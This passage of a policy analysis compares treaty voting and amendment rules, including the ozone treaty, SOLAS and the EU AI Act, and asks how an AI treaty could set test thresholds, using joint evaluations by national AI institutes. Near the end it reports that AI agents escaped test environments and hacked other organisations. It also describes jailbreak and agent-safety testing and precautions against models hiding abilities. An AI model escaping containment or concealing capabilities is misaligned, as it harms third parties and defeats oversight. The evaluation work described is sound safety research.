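The members of an AI treaty could divide decisions in the same way. They could lower the 65% threshold for cyber tasks by a vote, but require ratification before testing for a danger that the treaty did not list, such as manipulation. Governments would know roughly what they were agreeing to when they joined. But the treaty would take years to cover a new danger, so the first list would have to be broad.

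The ozone treaty's multipliers determine how much each chemical counts towards a shared limit, much as a marking guide in AI testing determines how much each task counts towards a score. The parties change limits and multipliers by the same procedure, so a government that loses an argument about the limit cannot reopen it by seeking new multipliers through an easier process.

### What the experts can and cannot do

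Three panels advise the parties, one on science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). They can tell governments that the ozone layer is recovering more slowly than expected, or that industry has a workable substitute and what it costs. The panels have no vote, but their regular assessments give governments an occasion to reconsider the limits, something the nuclear reporting annexes lack.

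The panels can also find problems that governments have not reported. In November 2026 they showed all the parties that atmospheric levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, did not match countries' reports. The response was mild. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked the scientists for more analysis.

Scientists can sample the air without permission from the country that polluted it, but an AI panel would need access to the models. Copying the ozone panels would therefore achieve little unless an AI treaty also gave the experts a right of access.

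### From half of consumption to two majorities

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the votes of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those parties had to represent at least half of the total consumption of all parties. A few large consumers could therefore block a change that nearly every other country wanted, even by staying away, because the total included the consumption of absent countries.

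The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* contained a second weighted vote, in which the same kind of blocking power favoured stricter limits. The treaty scheduled a 50% cut in CFCs from 1986 levels, to go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place. An AI treaty could similarly schedule a drop in its threshold from 65% to 60% after two years and require a large majority to cancel it.

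At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to drop the consumption requirement for adjustments. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, kept the two-thirds vote but added a concurrent majority rule, under which supporters must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new rule itself had to go through the slow route and took effect only in 1992.

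Developing countries had the most to gain from the change and were probably its main supporters. The 60 countries that were then parties accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). China and India, which attended without being parties, together had more than a third of the world's people, but their consumption would have given them little weight under the 1987 rule. The industrial countries still needed them to join, because hundreds of millions of new refrigerators in China and India could have undone much of the benefit of other countries' cuts.

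The voting rule was only part of the bargain. Developing countries complained in London about quotas that drove away investors and the price of substitutes. The amendment created a fund to pay their agreed extra costs and confirmed that they could comply ten years later than others. Britain offered the fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money probably mattered more to them than the votes. The fund is still important, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, about half of it carried over from earlier contributions.

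The two-majority rule protects the industrial countries too. Roughly three-quarters of the parties are now developing countries, which could reach two-thirds on their own. Under the 1990 rule, they cannot impose a change unless a majority of the industrial countries voting also agree.

Because the 1987 rule based votes on current consumption, it would also have shifted votes towards the countries slowest to give up CFCs as the treaty succeeded. Industrial countries stopped most of their CFC use in the 1990s, while developing countries had ten more years to do so. The same problem would arise in any treaty that weights votes by the activity it restricts, since the members that restrict it least would gain a larger share of the vote.

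### Binding the losers, at least on paper

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from meetings in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The first set was adopted on 29 June 1990 and came into force 251 days later, according to the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The changes of November 1992 took about ten months, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Because each meeting also requires six months' notice, a government should allow well over a year for a proposal to take effect.

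Five of the seven rounds came in the first ten years, when scientists were finding that the original limits were far too weak. The pace then slowed, partly because there was less left to cut. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, treated decisions without unanimity as one of the treaty's legal innovations. But governments do not seem ever to have formally voted on an adjustment, so nobody has seen whether a large country would obey a limit after being outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain before the meeting ends.

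An outvoted developing country can notify the ozone treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The other parties then cannot use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against it until their next meeting has considered the matter. Any outvoted country could also leave the treaty, but the treaty bans trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so leaving would hurt the country's own industry.

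Agreement was also easier because manufacturers were developing substitutes by 1990, and some governments reported cooperation from their national industries. A chemical company can sell a different refrigerant after the limit falls, but an AI company whose best model fails a stricter test may have nothing comparable to sell until it fixes the model. The ozone record is strong evidence that a quick procedure can stay in use for decades, but weaker evidence that the procedure would survive a vote against the leading AI country.

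### When silence means yes

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules for the construction, equipment and operation of ships. Members meet in a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Under the 1960 version of the treaty, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of members had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none got enough acceptances, according to the IMO's *Conventions*. They had to write a new convention in 1974 to bring the changes into force.

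The 1974 convention reversed the meaning of silence for nearly all of the technical annex. Its Article VIII, reprinted in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* (2004), works as follows:

1. A member proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least a third of all members must be present.
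3. Members have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year that the committee can set by the same majority.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of members object, or if members with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every member that has not objected.

SOLAS had 162 members in May 2016, according to the University of Oslo's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (1974). With that membership, as few as 36 governments could adopt an amendment at a thinly attended meeting, but 55 would have to object to block it by number alone. An amendment that was not blocked would also bind governments that had paid no attention to it.

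The IMO says that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A set adopted in November 2014 took effect on 1 July 2016, about 19 months later. It is number 75 on the Hong Kong Marine Department's list of SOLAS instruments, which includes the original convention. The procedure has become routine, unlike the nuclear one, which never has. However, the minimum wait of 18 months after adoption would be long for an AI test.

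A state that objects alone can't stop the amendment but doesn't have to follow it. However, the other members no longer have to accept its ships' safety certificates on that subject, so its shipowners may face inspections and delays in foreign ports that don't recognise them. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year and keep full recognition of its certificates. Amendments about a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect.

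An AI treaty could borrow most of this. A country that rejected a stricter test could keep using the old one at home, while other members refused to recognise its results and kept its models out of their markets. A new test might apply only to models that start training after a certain date, which would ease companies' objections but exempt existing dangerous models. Shutting models out of foreign markets would not sway a government that wanted a model mainly for its own military or researchers, because they could use it at home, whereas a ship has to call at foreign ports.

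| Rule | Support needed | How members with a large stake can block | Is a lone opponent bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustments, 1987 | Two-thirds of votes, with half of total consumption | Withhold support, if they have more than half of consumption | Yes |
| Ozone adjustments, 1990 rule | Two-thirds of votes, with majorities of developing and of other countries | Only by numbers, within their group | Yes |
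| SOLAS technical annex | Two-thirds of votes in committee, then silence | Object, if they have at least half of tonnage | No |

### Five states and their computers

Computing capacity is the most obvious measure of a country's stake in AI. Suppose five states share 100 votes in proportion to their AI data centre capacity. A has 50, B has 30, C has 10, and D and E have 5 each. The five states vote on whether to allow three attempts per task instead of one.

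If a change needs 67 votes, it cannot pass without A, because the other four states have only 50 votes between them. A and B together have 80, which is enough to pass it. Without B, A needs C, D and E, for a total of 70. If even D stays out, the total is 65 and the change fails. So A has a veto, and B has one too unless all the small states side with A.

If a change needs 75 votes, A can no longer pass anything without B. Each now has a veto, and together they can adopt any change, so the votes of C, D and E never affect the result.

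The Banzhaf count, named after an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s, measures this. It takes every combination of states with enough votes to win and counts how often each state is decisive, meaning that the combination would fail without it. With 67 votes needed, there are nine winning combinations. Eight contain both A and B, with any or none of the small states. The ninth is A with C, D and E. A is decisive in all nine and B in seven, while each small state is decisive only in the ninth.

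| State | Share of capacity | Decisive with 67 votes needed | Decisive with 75 votes needed | Decisive if four states with half of capacity must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 30% | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 5% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 5% | 1 | 0 | 4 |

C has twice the capacity of D but the same power under either threshold. At 75 votes, the small states hold 20% of the votes but have no power. If one point of capacity moved from B to C, C's power would not change at either threshold. If a second point moved, A and C could reach 67 votes with either D or E, and C would be decisive three times instead of once.

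The last column applies the ozone treaty's 1987 rule, with capacity in place of consumption. Two-thirds of five states means four, and any four of these have at least half of the capacity, so all five states have equal power. A small change in shares would end this equality. If A had 51% and B 29%, the other four would have just under half and A would gain a veto. The European Union's usual qualified majority is a similar double test, based on states and population.

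The count treats every combination as equally likely, but real alliances are not equally likely. If C, D and E were close allies of A, B would lose far more often than expected from its seven decisive positions. If they distrusted A, B would have something close to a veto. The count is most useful for identifying a rule that gives some members no power at all.

### Should the biggest AI countries get more votes?

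The main argument for weighting votes is that the treaty needs the states that have the models. If each state had one vote, C, D and E could adopt an excellent test with B's help, but A could then withhold its models, much as Syria withheld cooperation after losing the OPCW vote. A government that knows it cannot lose the most important votes also has less reason to stay out of the treaty.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that draws partly on conversations with language models, offers some historical support for this. It suggests that weighted votes make powerful states more willing to join, and that the lack of them may have kept the United States out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. It also describes a compromise in Intelsat, a satellite organisation that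 the United States could have built alone, in which it gave up a little control in return for broader participation. For important decisions, the United States at first needed the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes, which dropped to 8.5% if they had not agreed after 60 days.

But the same note predicts that weaker states will fear exploitation and comply less well. It finds weighted votes mainly in development banks and commodity organisations, and raises the question of whether states accept them only where members contribute a lot of money. That would be a serious problem for an AI testing body. A country with a large vote in a bank bears much of the loss when it approves a bad loan, but if a country with half of the world's AI capacity blocked a stricter test for cyberattacks, many of the victims might live in countries with no computing capacity and no votes.

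Weighting also gives the most power to the governments whose companies the tests restrict. Such a government could use its veto badly even in good faith, because its officials will hear every day from companies that think three attempts per task is unrealistic, and much less often from a hospital abroad that might suffer the attack.

Someone would also have to measure each country's capacity. SOLAS counts ships by the flag they fly, which gives Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands large shares because foreign owners register ships there. AI capacity could likewise be counted by ownership or location, since companies build data centres abroad. If data centres with 17 of A's 50 points are in C, counting by location leaves A with 33 votes and C with 27. Because a decision needs 67 votes, A could no longer block one alone, even though it has as many chips as before. The members would also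 have to decide whether to count older chips and whether to believe what governments say about military computers.

Even an agreed figure would not last long. If B expands its capacity by about 15% while the others' capacity stays the same, its share rises just above 33% and it gains a full veto under the 67-vote rule. A yearly recount would give governments a reason to build more data centres just before each count. Fixed shares would avoid that, but would soon stop reflecting who has the technology. China and India mattered to the ozone treaty because of their expected future consumption, which a count of current consumption could not measure.

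The ozone parties later removed the need to measure each country's stake by requiring a separate majority in each group of countries. This works better when each group has dozens of countries than when only A and B have frontier AI companies. A and B would form a group of two, in which a majority requires both, so each would again have a veto.

The ship safety approach seems more promising, because it counts a large stake only when a government objects. If the members copied it exactly, A could stop a change alone, since it has half of the world's AI computing capacity. The members could require at least one other state to join the objection. A would then have to persuade B, C, D or E in public that the stricter test was a mistake, though with that much capacity it could probably find an ally.

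## How the European Union changes its AI thresholds

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the EU's AI thresholds. A change takes effect unless at least 20 of the 27 member governments or a majority of the elected European Parliament object, so no government can block a change by itself. This is probably the closest existing thing to a multinational procedure for setting AI thresholds.

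However, the procedure now covers only one number, a compute threshold, which is measured in the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies set most of the capability thresholds.

### A presumption that companies can contest

The Act has rules for all "general-purpose" AI models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". A company with a model in the stricter group must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model belongs in that group if it has "high-impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

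A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of word fragments it trains on, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion fragments, it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The company then has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Companies can usually predict this, because they have to plan their computing before training starts.

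A company whose model is over the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to base the argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also put a model that is under the threshold in the stricter group, using criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

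The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the argument about a model's systemic risk. If the threshold goes out of date, the Commission can still designate a dangerous model below it as posing systemic risk.

### How the number changes

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds, and add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge capabilities, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a rule that it makes with power lent by Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, a copy of the relevant provisions, gives the steps:

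1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The EU's treaties set the majorities needed to object to an act. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. The Council needs at least 72% of the governments, or 20 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any eight governments can therefore prevent an objection by declining to join it. Under the ship safety treaty's tacit acceptance procedure, by contrast, objections from just over a third of the members can defeat an amendment.

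If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 1 February 2027, it would normally take effect by early May, or by early August if someone asked for more time. Drafting and consultation would take additional time before adoption.

Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject an act as a whole. If the Commission proposed raising the threshold to 10^26, a majority that preferred 3 × 10^25 would have to reject the act and hope for a better one. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, though acts already in force would remain in force. The power renews automatically when its current five-year term ends in 2029, unless either institution opposes the renewal.

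The European Commission has a duty to update the EU threshold when "necessary", but no deadline for doing so. No official has a similar duty to update the nuclear reporting annexes. A government could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would have to convince the EU's Court of Justice that a change had become necessary, and the Commission has wide discretion over that kind of judgement.

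### Up or down?

The Commission could have good reasons to raise or lower the threshold. It said in 2024 that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it as companies use more compute. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so the threshold already covered more than a few leading models.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a new method cuts the compute a model needs by three-quarters, a company can match a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP with one that takes 5 × 10^24. The presumption of high-impact capabilities would not apply to the new model.

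A threshold that follows the leading models may also stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become safer because a competitor releases a stronger one. Defences may improve in the meantime, but that is separate from how the model ranks. The drafters of an AI treaty would need to decide whether the threshold should track the leading models or a fixed level of danger before they let officials update it.

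The Commission could also use the same procedure to add a benchmark, such as a score on a set of cyber tasks. Its research arm has published six studies of methods and benchmarks for these models, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. A benchmark score would only help decide which models fall under the stricter rules, not whether a company could release them.

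### Who can run an official test

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model itself, either when a company's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative, but it does not need the Board's consent. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test and can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses may be fined.

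National governments had more say over the procedure for these tests. The Commission had to set it out in an implementing act, which a committee of national officials votes on before it is adopted. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee reaches no decision, the Commission can often go ahead, but not if 14 or more governments oppose the draft. The committee supported this draft, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

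The EU's implementing act covers how companies must provide access, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can defend itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The act entered into force on 10 August 2026. Its rules govern how an evaluation is conducted and apparently leave the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring to the AI Office and its experts.

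It takes 14 governments to hold up the rules for inspecting a model and 20 to stop a new threshold. Similarly, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention made its list of chemicals easier to change than its rules on access to sensitive sites.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises on classifying models and on evaluation methods, and it can push the AI Office to act. The Commission appointed the experts for two-year terms, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June. The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter group. An alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 if all the seats are filled.

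Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the AI panel, so the panel's experts can raise a problem but cannot order a test. They are still better placed than the IAEA's safeguards advisers, who mostly answer questions in confidence. The panel's alerts can include information it gathered on its own initiative, and the AI Office must tell the Board about any formal measure that follows.

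### The thresholds that companies write

The Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk but does not list the tests. Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it or show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

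Under that chapter, each company writes its own safety framework. It must define risk tiers for four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company explains what safeguards each tier requires and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also chooses the evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. They must elicit the model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and include precautions against the model hiding them. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but the company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

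One company could therefore set the threshold for a cyber tier at 65 of 100 tasks solved, with ten attempts at each, while a competitor used different tasks and a different threshold. Both might comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons. Companies know their own models best, and this arrangement lets them replace an outdated test without waiting for a vote. But a company close to its own threshold has an incentive to conclude that the threshold should be higher.

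| Decision | Who makes it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold and official benchmarks | Commission | Parliament, or 20 governments with 65% of the population |
| Procedure for official evaluations | Commission | Committee of national officials |
| Contents of an official evaluation | AI Office and its experts | A court, if the company sues |
| Risk tiers and routine evaluations | The company | AI Office, if it finds them inadequate |

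*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which several safety groups and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

### A taskforce for evaluation standards

Before the code was finished, Paskov and colleagues pointed out in *GPAI Evaluation Standards Taskforce* (2024) that the EU had made evaluations compulsory although no standards existed for judging their quality. A company's test could therefore be weak and still count as an evaluation.

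They proposed a permanent taskforce inside the bodies the Act had created. It would develop standards for four properties. Internal validity means a score reflects the model's ability rather than a flaw in the set-up, such as a broken tool. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means another team can get the same result, and portability means that team can run the test on other models and systems. Companies would commit to supporting the taskforce's work.

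A standard of this kind would not change the threshold but would limit a company's control over everything that produces the score. If the standard fixed the number of attempts for a cyber test, two companies' results would at least be comparable. The taskforce would also need continued access to new models and methods, which companies might be slow to give.

The code includes part of the idea, as it calls for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The taskforce does not appear to exist. The scientific panel, the Commission's research arm and a lead scientific adviser appointed by the AI Office share some of its intended work, but none of them is specifically responsible for deciding what counts as a good enough test and revising that standard as models change.

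### The record by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have changed the 10^25 threshold or proposed a change to it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Articles 51, 68 (which creates the scientific panel), 90 or 92. It restated Article 97, which governs delegated acts, mainly to add powers on other subjects.

The same law slightly weakened the code of practice. The Commission can no longer approve the code through an implementing act, and the law's preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that follows one is not formally presumed to have met its duties. The law also gave the AI Office the power to inspect AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes the system and the underlying model.

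The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models have systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

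The most serious cases concern AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents, and it later asked how many there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information.

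There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used its power under Article 92 to test a model, or that the panel has issued an alert. Only four months have passed, though, and a regulator would sensibly ask for documents first.

Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by covering models before release, but governments would then have to open their companies' most secret work to inspection.

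### Why rivals would struggle to copy it

The EU's procedure depends on institutions that took decades to build, and a treaty between the United States and China would start without them. A company or a government can sue the Commission if it exceeds its powers, and the Commission can take a government to court for ignoring EU law. Voters elect the Parliament, which can reject a threshold. Ministers have long accepted losing some votes because they expect to win others, on subjects from fishing to banking.

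The member states also gave up less than it may seem. Most of the companies with models near the frontier are American or Chinese, so a stricter threshold mainly burdens companies outside the EU. The Act also excludes military and national security uses. When the governments of France, Germany and Italy saw a threat to European developers in late 2023, they pushed for self-regulation through codes of conduct. The EU is therefore good evidence that states will delegate a threshold to officials, but weak evidence that a state with a leading company would.

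Foreign companies comply because they want to sell in the EU. That gives the Commission power over firms whose governments never agreed to its rules, but not over those governments. The US government has opposed international regulation of AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*) and would be unlikely to accept an outside executive body with the Commission's powers.

The voting rule would be a problem even if the politics were easier. Suppose that A and B, the two leading AI states, let a secretariat change the threshold unless members object. If it takes both states to block a change, the secretariat can tighten the rules over A's protest whenever B stays silent, which B may be glad to do if only A's model is affected. If one objection is enough, each state has a veto, and the procedure is consensus with a deadline for objecting. The EU avoids this choice because it has 27 members,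 few of which have a frontier AI company to protect.

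## National AI institutes writing tests together

Nine countries and the European Union already write and run AI tests together through a network of government institutes. One member, the United States, is home to several leading AI companies. But a company faces no consequences if its model does badly in a joint test. The joint tests are most useful for measuring how much results can differ between friendly testers who have no reason to cheat.

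### A network without a vote

Governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

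China is not a member of the institutes' network, so the network's record is evidence about cooperation between countries that are mostly on good terms. China does have organisations that do related work. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, named the Chinese AI Safety Network as one that might play a similar role to the institutes.

Members seem to decide by discussion, without a voting rule. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that members agreed on in San Diego, such as stating a test's purpose beforehand and reporting uncertainty, and five questions they left open, including which details of a test to share. The American institute, CAISI (2026), called the outcome a "preliminary consensus" and promised to keep advocating for US interests. A member that disagrees can apparently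 keep testing in its own way.

The network also appears to have no power to make a company hand over a model or a member adopt a test. Its members have agreed on a good deal about how to run tests but very little about which scores should cause concern, and the network has set no capability threshold. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), came out in July 2026, 20 months after the first joint exercise. The document is advice for outside testers and covers automated tests of models, such as sets of questions that software can mark. It does not cover tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most problems specific to AI agents.

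Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an international AI agency could grow out of the network and later monitor whether countries were following agreed safeguards. The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name and concentrated on measurement. That probably makes it easier for the current US government to stay, but it moves the network further from Belfield's plan.

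### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They all tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks that they knew were probably too easy. They wanted to compare methods, as they explain in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

On a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. Fixing both raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

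| Institute | Maths problems | Reading test | Prompts for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before the fix) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The model scored higher in the United States than in Britain and Singapore because the Americans had deliberately spent extra time improving their prompts. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, the model would have been above it in the United States and below it in the other two countries. Debugging could not have resolved the difference, since nobody had made a mistake. The institutes found it helpful to report a range of scores across prompting strategies,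 but when the threshold falls inside that range, the range does not determine whether the model meets it.

The maths gap closed because experts met every week and let each other read their code. Rival governments might agree to that for a benchmark of school maths. They would find it harder to agree for a test of cyberattack skills, because the code and transcripts may reveal what their specialists know.

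### Ten languages and a copyright problem

The second exercise, finished by June 2025, tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Nine members took part, all except the United States. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

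Singapore led the work, ran the tests in every language and wrote the guide for graders. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts between them, and each graded answers in one to three languages. Australia and Japan also repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, with slightly different computing set-ups.

On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. A language model graded the same answers and disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In many of these disagreements, the automated grader accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the worst case, a treaty body that replaced its human graders with a model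 could shift a Japanese score by almost 19 points without changing the questions or the threshold.

The Canadian institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, found a legal problem with one prompt. The prompt asked for help that was supposed to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so a model that helped did nothing wrong there. States could agree on the exact wording of a test item and still disagree about the right answer, so a common test of lawful behaviour would also need a rule on which country's law applies.

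### Agents, fraud and stolen flags

The same nine members published the third exercise in July 2025 for a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This time they tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

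Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. An agent might be told to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password, or to look for a fake passport, which it should refuse to do. There were 156 tasks, in English and eight other languages. Most came from public benchmarks, including one that France contributed, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. The institutes then translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English answers.

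One agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. The graders often disagreed about what counted as safe, such as whether an agent could send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. One automated grader differed from the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter.

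In some Farsi tests, the agents looked safer than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at using the translated tools and often failed to finish the harmful task as a result. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A low score for harmful behaviour can therefore be due to incompetence, and a more capable model may score higher.

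Britain led the second half, on cyber skills. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, called E and F in the report, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks: Intercode, with 79, and Cybench, with 40 harder ones. Canada, Kenya and Korea helped analyse the results. The United States was not a participant, but the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. They then changed one setting at a time:

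- Rewriting the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools made no significant difference overall.
- Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes.
- Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. (The report's list of key findings has the two the wrong way round.)

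The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode tasks and 10% of the Cybench tasks. Both benchmarks would fit a treaty that required "capture-the-flag tasks", but under a 65% threshold, Model E would need extra safeguards on the first and not on the second. The settings might matter more for stronger models, but this evidence suggests that a government with one seat in the process should want it on the committee that picks the tasks.

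The number of attempts would also have affected the scores if the testers had counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded. In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F had both successes and failures on 45 tasks, and Model E did on 39.

Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. These tasks came from a public benchmark that other researchers had already used. Fewer people would be able to check secret tasks for such mistakes.

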